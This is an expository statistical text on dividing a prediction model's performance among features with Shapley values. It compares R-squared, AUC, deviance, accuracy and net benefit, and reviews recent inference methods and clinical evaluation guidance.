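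A random forest has no coefficient to test, so Williamson and colleagues use *sample splitting*. They estimate the score with the feature on one half of the people and the score without it on the other half. The two scores then have separate sampling errors that can't cancel, so their difference is approximately normal even for a useless feature, unless all the features together are useless. Sample splitting is distinct from cross-fitting, and a researcher can use both by dividing each half into folds.

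Splitting the sample makes the estimate less precise. For 1,000 people from the invented population, marker B's contribution to AUC after A has a standard error of 0.015 if we estimate both AUCs on the same people, and 0.030 if we estimate each on a separate half.

A tiny contribution often doesn't matter in practice but will still be statistically significant in a large enough sample. Both papers therefore let the researcher test whether importance exceeds a chosen threshold δ instead of zero.

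Williamson and Feng adapt sample splitting to Shapley shares by making use of the baseline. On the first part of the data, they estimate the share plus the baseline, which for AUC is 0.5 for a useless feature. On the second part, they estimate only the baseline. The test statistic is

$$T=\frac{\big[\hat\phi_j+\hat v(\varnothing)\big]_{1}-\big[\hat v(\varnothing)\big]_{2}-\delta}{\sqrt{\hat\sigma_j^2/n_1+2\hat\sigma_\varnothing^2/n_2}},$$

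where the subscripts 1 and 2 stand for the two parts, σ̂ⱼ² and σ̂_∅² are the estimated variances for the share and the baseline, and a value above 1.645 is significant at the 5% level.

A nonzero baseline helps only if its estimate varies from sample to sample. The baseline for accuracy does vary, because the proportion of healthy people differs between samples. But a constant prediction has an AUC of exactly 0.5 in every sample if ties earn half credit. Adding and subtracting 0.5 leaves the estimated share unchanged and adds no sampling error that would make its distribution normal. R-squared has a similar problem, since its baseline is practically always zero. For these two measures, the test therefore has less theoretical support than the argument suggests. Scoring the subsets with the feature and those without it on different people, as Williamson and colleagues do for the full set, would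 give the test a more reliable basis.

### A simulation with 200 features

Williamson and Feng tested their method on simulated data with 200 normally distributed features. The outcome was the sum of a step function of X₁, another of X₃ and another of X₅, plus noise. Four other features were correlated with these three but had no effect of their own, and the remaining 193 were pure noise. All the features together have an R-squared of about 0.77, which divides as follows:

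| Feature | Role | True share of R-squared |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ | Affects the outcome | 0.19 |
| X₃ | Affects the outcome | 0.29 |
| X₅ | Affects the outcome | 0.23 |
| X₁₁ | Correlation of 0.7 with X₁ | 0.04 |
| X₁₂ and X₁₃ | Correlation of 0.3 with X₃ | 0.01 each |
| X₁₄ | Correlation of 0.05 with X₅ | About 0 |
| 193 others | Noise | 0 |

They generated 1,000 datasets for each of five sample sizes from 500 to 4,000 people, drew twice as many feature subsets as people, and trained boosted trees with XGBoost, as in the car-loan study. As the sample grew, the proportion of 95% intervals that contained the true share rose to the nominal 95%. The test had nearly full power for the three features that affect the outcome and little power for the four correlated ones, whose shares are close to zero. For a noise feature, it rejected the null hypothesis at the nominal rate. The estimates also ranked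 the features more accurately than average absolute SHAP values did.

The simulation is good evidence that the theory works in favourable conditions. Each tree could split on only one feature, so the models could represent only sums of single-feature effects, and the true function was exactly such a sum. The simulation used only R-squared, so it doesn't show whether the intervals or the test work for AUC.

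Even a test with the right error rate produces false positives when there are many features. Testing all 193 noise features at the 5% level would flag about ten in each dataset. Burk and colleagues recommend choosing a correction for multiple testing that suits the study's purpose. In exploratory work it is often enough to limit the expected proportion of false positives among the flagged features, whereas a confirmatory study should limit the chance of any false positive.

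### Predicting deaths in intensive care

Williamson and Feng then used 4,000 intensive care records to divide AUC among 37 features for predicting deaths in hospital. The features included age, sex and weight, and the lowest, average and highest values of measurements such as heart rate over the first 48 hours. They ran the analysis once with boosted trees and once with neural networks.

Both analyses gave the largest share to the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures how conscious a patient is, although the trees favoured its average and the networks its maximum. The confidence intervals were wide. To compare the two rankings, Williamson and Feng used *Kendall's tau*, which is the proportion of pairs of features that both rankings put in the same order minus the proportion that they put in opposite orders. They did the same for SHAP and for LIME, a method that explains each prediction with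 a simple local model:

| Method | Kendall's tau between trees and networks | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| SPVIM | 0.71 | 86% |
| LIME | 0.39 | 70% |
| SHAP | 0.37 | 69% |

The result supports the claim that SPVIM depends less on the learning algorithm. SHAP and LIME describe fitted models, and two models with similar accuracy can rely on different features, so the result doesn't show that either method described its model inaccurately. Agreement between the two analyses also doesn't prove that either is accurate, because they could share an error.

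Each SPVIM analysis took two hours and needed models for only 119 different subsets. But with 37 features, 4,000 draws using the published algorithm's weights should produce about 3,000 different subsets. Using those weights to draw only the *size* of each subset, and then picking any subset of that size, would produce about 135, which suggests that the study did something like this.

The difference changes the quantity being estimated. Excluding the empty and full sets, 97% of the draws would then contain either one feature or all but one, instead of 25%. The estimated shares would be close to the average of feature-alone and leave-one-out importance, adjusted to add up to the right total. That average equals the Shapley share when features overlap only in pairs, as they almost entirely do in the 200-feature simulation. But each of three identical features would receive about half of what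 the three contribute together, instead of a third. The lowest, average and highest values of one measurement could easily overlap in this way, so the intensive-care shares need checking before anyone relies on their exact size.

### New methods in 2026

Several papers from 2026 extend statistical inference to other kinds of Shapley importance, but none of them covers AUC.

In *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026) provide confidence intervals for the mean absolute and mean squared SHAP values, two popular summaries of importance. They apply SHAP to the true conditional mean instead of a fitted model, so their target is a property of the population. Small errors in the estimated function directly affect an average SHAP value because, unlike an oracle's score, it isn't a maximum. They add correction terms that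 cancel these errors to first order. The absolute value also has a kink at zero, so they replace it with a smooth curve that approaches it as the sample grows.

The mean absolute SHAP value and the mean squared SHAP value do not measure performance, and the choice between them can matter as much as the choice between R-squared and AUC. In the invented population, the mean absolute value is 0.067 for marker A and 0.100 for marker B, but the mean squared value is 0.023 for A and 0.010 for B, which reverses their order. The method of Whitehouse and colleagues can provide valid confidence intervals for both summaries.

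Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, studies a version of SAGE with conditional averaging. Burk and colleagues had left confidence intervals for SAGE out of their software because nobody had established their coverage. Gnasso's value for a subset is

$$V(S)=-E\Big[\big(f(X)-E[f(X)\mid X_S]\big)^2\Big],$$

where f is a given model. The outcome Y doesn't appear in this formula. The shares divide the variance of the model's predictions, as Shapley effects do, and not its performance.

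Estimating V(S) requires simulating the missing features. Averaging a limited number of simulated predictions leaves random error, and squaring the gap turns that error into an upward bias. Gnasso avoids this bias by splitting the simulations into two halves, calculating the gap separately from each, and multiplying the two results. The errors in the two halves are independent, so the product doesn't have this bias.

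With 500 people and five independent features, the 95% intervals covered the true value in 91% to 96% of 100 simulated datasets. Correlation made them much less reliable:

| Correlation between X₁ and X₂ | Coverage for X₁ | Coverage for X₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 95% |
| 0.3 | 97% | 90% |
| 0.6 | 93% | 78% |
| 0.9 | 73% | 68% |

Larger samples did not fix the problem at a correlation of 0.9, because the standard errors remained too small. Gnasso recommends treating such features as one group or estimating the standard errors by resampling the data. The theory also excludes features with zero importance, for the same reason as before. In a simulation, the test rejected the null hypothesis for a useless feature in 4 of 80 datasets, which matches the expected 5% rate, but 80 datasets are too few to be sure.

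Williamson and Feng's method, SPVIM, retrains the model without the missing features, so it already accounts for their correlation with the remaining ones. Gnasso describes it as closer to marginal averaging and therefore sees valid inference for the conditional version as an open problem. But when f is the true conditional mean, Gnasso's shares equal the SPVIM shares of R-squared multiplied by the variance of the outcome. Gnasso's method is therefore most useful for studying a particular model without training others.

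*Variable Importance Identification Through Lazy Training for Binary Classification* (2026) tests whether a group of features improves predictions of a yes-or-no outcome, using the same logarithmic penalty as deviance. The method is a faster form of leave-one-out importance, not a Shapley method, because it measures what the group adds to the other features and doesn't average over subsets.

All these methods assume that the researcher chose which features to test before seeing the data. But researchers often calculate the shares, keep the features with the largest ones and then test those features on the same data. This produces too many false positives, because a useless feature is most likely to be selected when chance has inflated its share. *Selective Inference for Shapley-Based Feature Selection in Nonlinear Regression Models* (Shida, Shiraishi and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this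 by comparing the result only with hypothetical datasets that would have led to the same selection.

The importance score is the Shapley-weighted reduction in a regression's loss, which is its squared error plus a penalty for large coefficients. This score and the cross-validation error used to set the penalty are both quadratic functions of the outcomes, so the test statistics consistent with the selection form a set of intervals whose end points come from quadratic equations. The p-value is exact even in small samples if the noise is normal with a known variance. Because the method requires quadratic functions and normal noise, it can't be used with AUC or yes-or-no outcomes.

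Shida and colleagues selected two features out of ten in samples of 20, 40 and 60 cases, with 10,000 simulated datasets per setting. When no feature had any effect, their test rejected about 5% of the time, while a test that ignored the selection rejected too often. A simple alternative multiplies the ordinary p-value by the number of possible selections, here 1,530. It did not reject too often, but it had less power in the settings they displayed. On real data from eight sources, their test rejected more often than this alternative in every case with samples of 20 or 40, and in six out of eight with samples of 60.

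The null hypothesis for a selected feature is that adding it to a subset of the other selected features never reduces the error. Shida and colleagues show that two correlated features can have the same null hypothesis even though their scores differ. If only one of them affects the outcome, the hypothesis is false for both, so a significant result for either feature may be correct without showing which one affects the outcome.

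## Which measure answers which question

Marker A has the larger share of R-squared and marker B has the larger share of AUC. Which result to use depends on what people will do with the predictions.

### Ranking, risks and decisions

A hospital with more patients than scanning appointments only needs to know what order to scan them in, so AUC is a suitable measure. A doctor who tells a patient that their risk is 30% needs that number to be right, so R-squared or deviance is suitable. A clinic that treats everyone above a fixed risk needs to score the resulting decisions. Accuracy does this for a cut-off of one half, but that cut-off makes sense only if missing a case does as much harm as a false alarm.

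For other cut-offs, medical researchers often use *net benefit*. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, illustrate it with ADNEX, a model that predicts whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons often use a cut-off of 10% to decide on more extensive surgery. This implies that they would accept up to nine unnecessary operations for each one on a malignant tumour, so a false positive counts one ninth as much as a true positive. For a cut-off t, net benefit is

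$$\mathrm{NB}_t = \mathrm{TP} - \frac{t}{1-t}\,\mathrm{FP},$$

where TP and FP are the proportions of all patients who are true and false positives. The oracle flags everyone whose risk is above t. At a cut-off of one half, net benefit equals accuracy minus the proportion of healthy people. That proportion is a constant, so the two measures give the same Shapley shares.

Someone reporting marker A's share could use one of these sentences, adding that the figure is an average over the orders in which the markers could be added:

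| Purpose | Measure | What marker A's share means |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering people by risk | AUC | Marker A raises the chance of ranking an ill person above a healthy one by 8.6 percentage points, with ties counted as half. |
| Predicting accurate risks | R-squared | Marker A removes 13% of the squared error that remains when everyone is given the average risk. |
| Predicting accurate risks | Deviance | Marker A removes 10% of the uncertainty about who is ill. |
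| Deciding at a cut-off of 50% | Accuracy | Marker A leads to 4 more correct decisions per 100 people. |
| Deciding at a cut-off of 20% | Net benefit | Marker A is worth 9 extra true positives per 1,000 people, with no extra false positives. |

The last sentence depends heavily on the cut-off:

| Cut-off | Net benefit, no markers | Net benefit, both markers | Share of A | Share of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
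| 10% | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.044 | 0.103 | 0.009 | 0.050 |
| 30% | 0 | 0.043 | 0.030 | 0.013 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0 |

At a treatment threshold of 10%, neither marker adds anything, because everyone's risk is at least 10% and the clinic would treat them all without it. At 20%, B receives 84% of the gain because it separates people with a 10% risk from those with a 30% risk. At 50%, A receives all of the gain, as it does with accuracy.

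As with accuracy, the baseline can make up most of a model's net benefit. ADNEX had a net benefit of 0.44 among 894 women, with 414 true positives and 164 false positives. But 434 of the women had malignant tumours, so giving everyone extensive surgery would have had a net benefit of 0.43. Shapley values would divide only the remaining 0.014 among the model's features.

### Hand's objection to AUC

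R-squared and AUC don't require anyone to choose a cut-off, but both can be written as averages over cut-offs. For R-squared, the average is

$$R^2(S) = \frac{2}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}\int_0^1 (1-t)\,\big[\mathrm{NB}_t(S)-\mathrm{NB}_t(\varnothing)\big]\,dt.$$

The factor 1 − t puts the cut-offs on a common scale, where the harm of a missed case and the harm of a false alarm always add up to 1. On that scale, R-squared weights all cut-offs from 0 to 1 equally, while deviance gives more weight to those near 0 and 1. Because the Shapley rule is additive, a feature's share of R-squared is the same weighted average of its shares of net benefit. Marker A does well under R-squared because B adds nothing at cut-offs between 0.335 and 0.8, which carry nearly half the weight.

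AUC weights the cut-offs differently. Suppose a clinic picks a person at random and uses that person's predicted risk as its cut-off t. Each missed case costs 1 − t and each false alarm costs t. If the predicted risks are correct, the average cost per person is

$$2\,\theta(1-\theta)(1-\mathrm{AUC}),$$

where θ is the prevalence. The cut-offs therefore follow the distribution of the model's own predictions. With both markers, 95% of people have a predicted risk of 0.1 or 0.3, so AUC puts most of its weight on low cut-offs, where B matters more.

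In 2009 the statistician David Hand argued that this makes AUC incoherent. The relative weight of the two errors should depend on the problem, but AUC weights them differently for different classifiers. In the invented population, a model that uses only A predicts a risk of 0.2 or 0.9, so AUC evaluates it at those two cut-offs. For a model that uses only B, the cut-offs are 0.135 and 0.335. Hand proposed the *H-measure*, which uses the same distribution of weights for every classifier.

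The objection is especially strong for Shapley shares because each subset of features has its own oracle, with its own distribution of predicted risks. A feature's marginal contribution to AUC therefore reflects both the information it adds and a change in the implied costs.

Peter Flach, José Hernández-Orallo and Cèsar Ferri replied in 2011 that the problem comes from assuming that people always choose the best cut-off for their costs. Suppose instead that a clinic treats the people at highest risk until it runs out of places, and that every capacity, from nobody to the whole population, is equally likely. The expected proportion of correct decisions is then

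$$\tfrac{1}{2}+\theta(1-\theta)(2\,\mathrm{AUC}-1).$$

This formula is the same for every model and weights false positives and false negatives equally. Hand and his critics are both right about the mathematics, but they assume different ways of setting the cut-off. AUC has a coherent interpretation for someone who needs a ranking and doesn't yet know how many people they can treat. Hand's objection matters more for a clinic that acts at a fixed level of risk, where net benefit would be a better measure.

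Van Calster and colleagues also defend AUC, seeing "no grounds to call AUROC misleading" when an outcome is rare, because AUC is meant to measure only how well a model separates people with and without the outcome. They treat whether a model leads to better decisions as a separate question, which they would answer with net benefit. They also advise against replacing AUC with the area under the precision-recall curve, because the latter ignores true negatives and depends on prevalence.

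*Area under the ROC Curve has the most consistent evaluation* argues for AUC because the measure is stable as prevalence changes. Across 156 simulated scenarios, AUC varied least of 18 measures, both in its scores for individual models and in its ranking of them. However, the other 17 measures all depend on a cut-off and do not include R-squared or deviance. AUC's stability is useful for finding out whether a marker separates the ill from the healthy equally well in two places, but less useful for deciding whether to pay for the marker, since the marker's practical value can change with prevalence.

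### Do useful markers barely move AUC?

Cardiologists have known for decades that blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol help predict heart disease. Many researchers judged new markers by how much they increased AUC, which was usually very little. Cook (2007), in *Use and Misuse of the Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve in Risk Prediction*, argued that this standard would have rejected even some of the established risk factors.

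Cook's evidence came from 26,901 women who took part in the Women's Health Study for an average of ten years. A model with age alone had an AUC of 0.70, using a version for outcomes that occur over time. Cook added each of the other risk factors to age separately and also calculated its likelihood-ratio statistic, which measures how much better the model fits the data:

| Added to age | Likelihood-ratio statistic | AUC |
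|---|---|---|
| Systolic blood pressure | 148.8 | 0.74 |
| Smoking | 121.1 | 0.73 |
| HDL cholesterol | 85.7 | 0.73 |
| Total cholesterol | 33.3 | 0.72 |
| LDL cholesterol | 28.8 | 0.71 |

The model with age, blood pressure and smoking had an AUC of 0.76, and adding any one of the cholesterol measurements raised it only to 0.77. Cook concluded that differences between the risk factors showed up in the likelihood but not in the AUC.

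The table only partly supports this. It is better evidence that gains in AUC look small than that AUC ranks features badly, because AUC puts the five factors in the same order as the likelihood does, apart from one tie that may be due to rounding. The likelihood-ratio statistic also grows with the number of people, so a large value in a study of this size shows that an association is real but does not show that it is large.

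Cook's argument about treatment is more convincing. If a marker triples someone's ten-year risk from 1% to 3%, they would probably get the same treatment as before, but a rise from 8% to 24% would change the treatment recommended at the time. AUC uses only ranks, so it doesn't distinguish these cases. It can also give the difference between risks of 1.0% and 1.1% as much weight as the difference between 5% and 20%.

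Part of the problem is that readers compare AUC with a maximum of 1, which may be impossible to achieve. A model is perfectly calibrated if its predicted risks match the observed ones. Cook notes that such a model can't have an AUC above 0.83 if risks are spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the invented disease, the highest possible AUC using both markers is 0.718.

### Measures of reclassification

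Pencina, D'Agostino and colleagues (2008), in *Evaluating the added predictive ability of a new marker*, proposed two alternatives to the increase in AUC. They mention a study in which C-reactive protein and a parent's history of heart attack raised the AUC from only 0.805 to 0.808, although about 30% of the women moved to a different risk category. Moving people is useful only if they move in the right direction, so Pencina and colleagues defined the *net reclassification improvement* (NRI) as

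$$\mathrm{NRI} = \big[P(\text{up}\mid \text{ill})-P(\text{down}\mid \text{ill})\big]-\big[P(\text{up}\mid \text{healthy})-P(\text{down}\mid \text{healthy})\big].$$

"Up" and "down" mean that the new model puts a person in a higher or lower risk category than the old one did.

Their other measure, the *integrated discrimination improvement* (IDI), is the increase in the gap between the mean predicted risks of ill and healthy people, and it needs no categories. As shown earlier, this gap equals R-squared when the predictions are the true risks, so the IDI is then the gain in R-squared. In data from the Framingham Heart Study, HDL cholesterol significantly improved both NRI and IDI without a meaningful increase in AUC.

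Both measures became popular, and both have serious problems. Cook (2018), in *Quantifying the added value of new biomarkers*, warns that NRI can vary widely with the choice of categories. This is easy to see when marker B joins a model that already uses A:

| Boundaries between risk categories | NRI |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 25% | 0.17 |
| 15% | 0.36 |
| 15% and 25% | 0.53 |
| None (any change in risk counts) | 0.56 |

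Using the prevalence as the only boundary gives NRI better mathematical properties, but the boundary may have no medical meaning. In the Women's Health Study, the average risk was about 3%, below the 7.5% threshold recommended for statins. Using that average as the boundary would label 28% of the women as high risk.

More seriously, neither NRI nor IDI is *proper*, so wrong probabilities can score better than the true ones. Jørgen Hilden showed this, and Cook notes that both measures may therefore show an improvement for a marker that adds nothing. In the invented population, suppose someone replaces the correct risk of 0.1 with 0 and the other three risks with 1. This uses no new information and makes the predictions much worse, lowering R-squared from 0.185 to −1.14. Yet both measures show an improvement, with an IDI of +0.17 and an NRI without categories of +0.61.

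NRI also can't be divided with the Shapley rule, because it compares two models instead of scoring one, and the comparisons needn't add up. For example, NRI without categories is 0.37 for adding A to a model with no markers and 0.56 for then adding B, a total of 0.93, but only 0.71 for adding both at once. The Shapley rule needs a value for each subset of markers, and no set of values can produce these figures as differences.

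Significance tests for NRI are also unreliable. *A confidence ellipse for the Net Reclassification Improvement* cites Pencina's observation that even NRI values below 0.01 can be statistically significant, and Pepe and colleagues' view that no valid inference methods existed.

### Guidance in 2025 and 2026

In *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (*The Lancet Digital Health*, December 2025), Van Calster and colleagues reviewed 32 measures for models that predict yes-or-no outcomes. They asked whether each measure was proper and whether it kept statistical performance separate from the consequences of decisions. Seventeen measures met both conditions, and only the F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, met neither. They call NRI invalid because it is improper. They recommend that every study report AUC, a calibration plot, a measure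 of clinical utility such as net benefit, and a plot of the predicted risks for people with and without the outcome.

The guidance criticizes accuracy, which is improper at any cut-off other than one half. When the researchers recalibrated ADNEX to the women in their study, every strictly proper measure improved, but most summary measures of classification at the 10% cut-off got worse. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine*, a guide for clinicians and researchers, also warns against relying on accuracy when a condition is rare.

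This list is for judging a whole model, not for dividing its performance among features. A plot, for example, can't be divided. Van Calster and colleagues find proper overall measures, such as R-squared and deviance, more useful for comparing models on the same data than for judging a single model. A Shapley share is an average of such comparisons, so there is a good case for using one of these as the main measure when the purpose is to predict risks. The drawback, which Van Calster and colleagues acknowledge, is that the values have no intuitive interpretation.

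### How much the choice matters in practice

The choice of measure can make little difference. In the HIV study by Williamson and colleagues, accuracy and AUC agreed on the top five groups of features, and the findings were in line with an earlier analysis of the same viruses that used R-squared and a slightly different outcome. The researchers wanted a shortlist of genetic features for the analysis of two antibody trials, and the choice of measure would have changed that shortlist little. But a rule that kept every group above a fixed importance could have given different lists, because the measures disagreed about how important each group was. The study measured how much each group improved predictions based on geographic region alone, so its results resemble feature-alone importance more than Shapley shares.

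*AICO* (Giesecke, Horel and Jirachotkulthorn, 2026) scores a feature by replacing its value with a typical one and taking the median increase in a fitted model's error. In a test on simulated data with 19 features, 12 of which affected the outcome, the ranking was again the same under squared and absolute error, though the sizes of the scores differed.

This is weak evidence that the choice of measure doesn't matter, because squared error and absolute error are closely related. Replacing a value increases one for a given person exactly when it increases the other, so the method's significance test must give the same result for both. The choice of method made a larger difference. The feature that AICO ranked first came sixth under leave-one-out importance and seventh under SHAP.

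In the car-loan study, the same two features accounted for most of the gain under all seven measures, but the order of the others changed. Cook's five risk factors ranked in the same order under AUC and likelihood. These examples suggest that a feature far ahead of the others will often stay ahead under another measure. Rankings are less certain to hold for features with similar shares, or for a rare feature with a large effect, such as marker A.

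### Several measures, or a weighted mix

Reporting shares under several measures shows whether the ranking of features depends on the measure, but it doesn't tell a clinic which marker to buy if the rankings disagree. It also lets researchers emphasize whichever result they prefer. Van Calster and colleagues recommend publishing study protocols in advance to prevent such "performance hacking". For Shapley shares, the protocol should name the main measure and the decision it is meant to inform, including the cut-off if there is one. The other measures can serve as checks. R-squared and deviance both reward accurate probabilities, so agreement between them is a weak check, less informative than agreement between R-squared and AUC.

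Combining the measures into a single score leaves the disagreement in place, because the ranking of the features then depends on the weights chosen for the measures. By additivity, each feature's combined share is a weighted average of its separate shares, so it adds no new information about the feature. In the invented population, marker A comes first if AUC has less than 61% of the weight, and marker B comes first if AUC has more.

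Even equal weights aren't neutral, because the ranking of features can depend on the units of each measure. An equal mix of AUC and R-squared gives A a share of 0.108 and B a share of 0.094. Replacing AUC with the Gini coefficient, which doubles the AUC shares, puts B ahead, with 0.160 to A's 0.151.

Averaging measures is easier to justify when they have the same units and the weights describe something real. Suppose half of a country's clinics treat people above a risk of 20%, the other half treat people above 30%, and all serve similar populations. Net benefit is measured in true positives at both thresholds, so the health service can average the two sets of shares. Marker A's average share is then 20 true positives per 1,000 people, and marker B's is 31.
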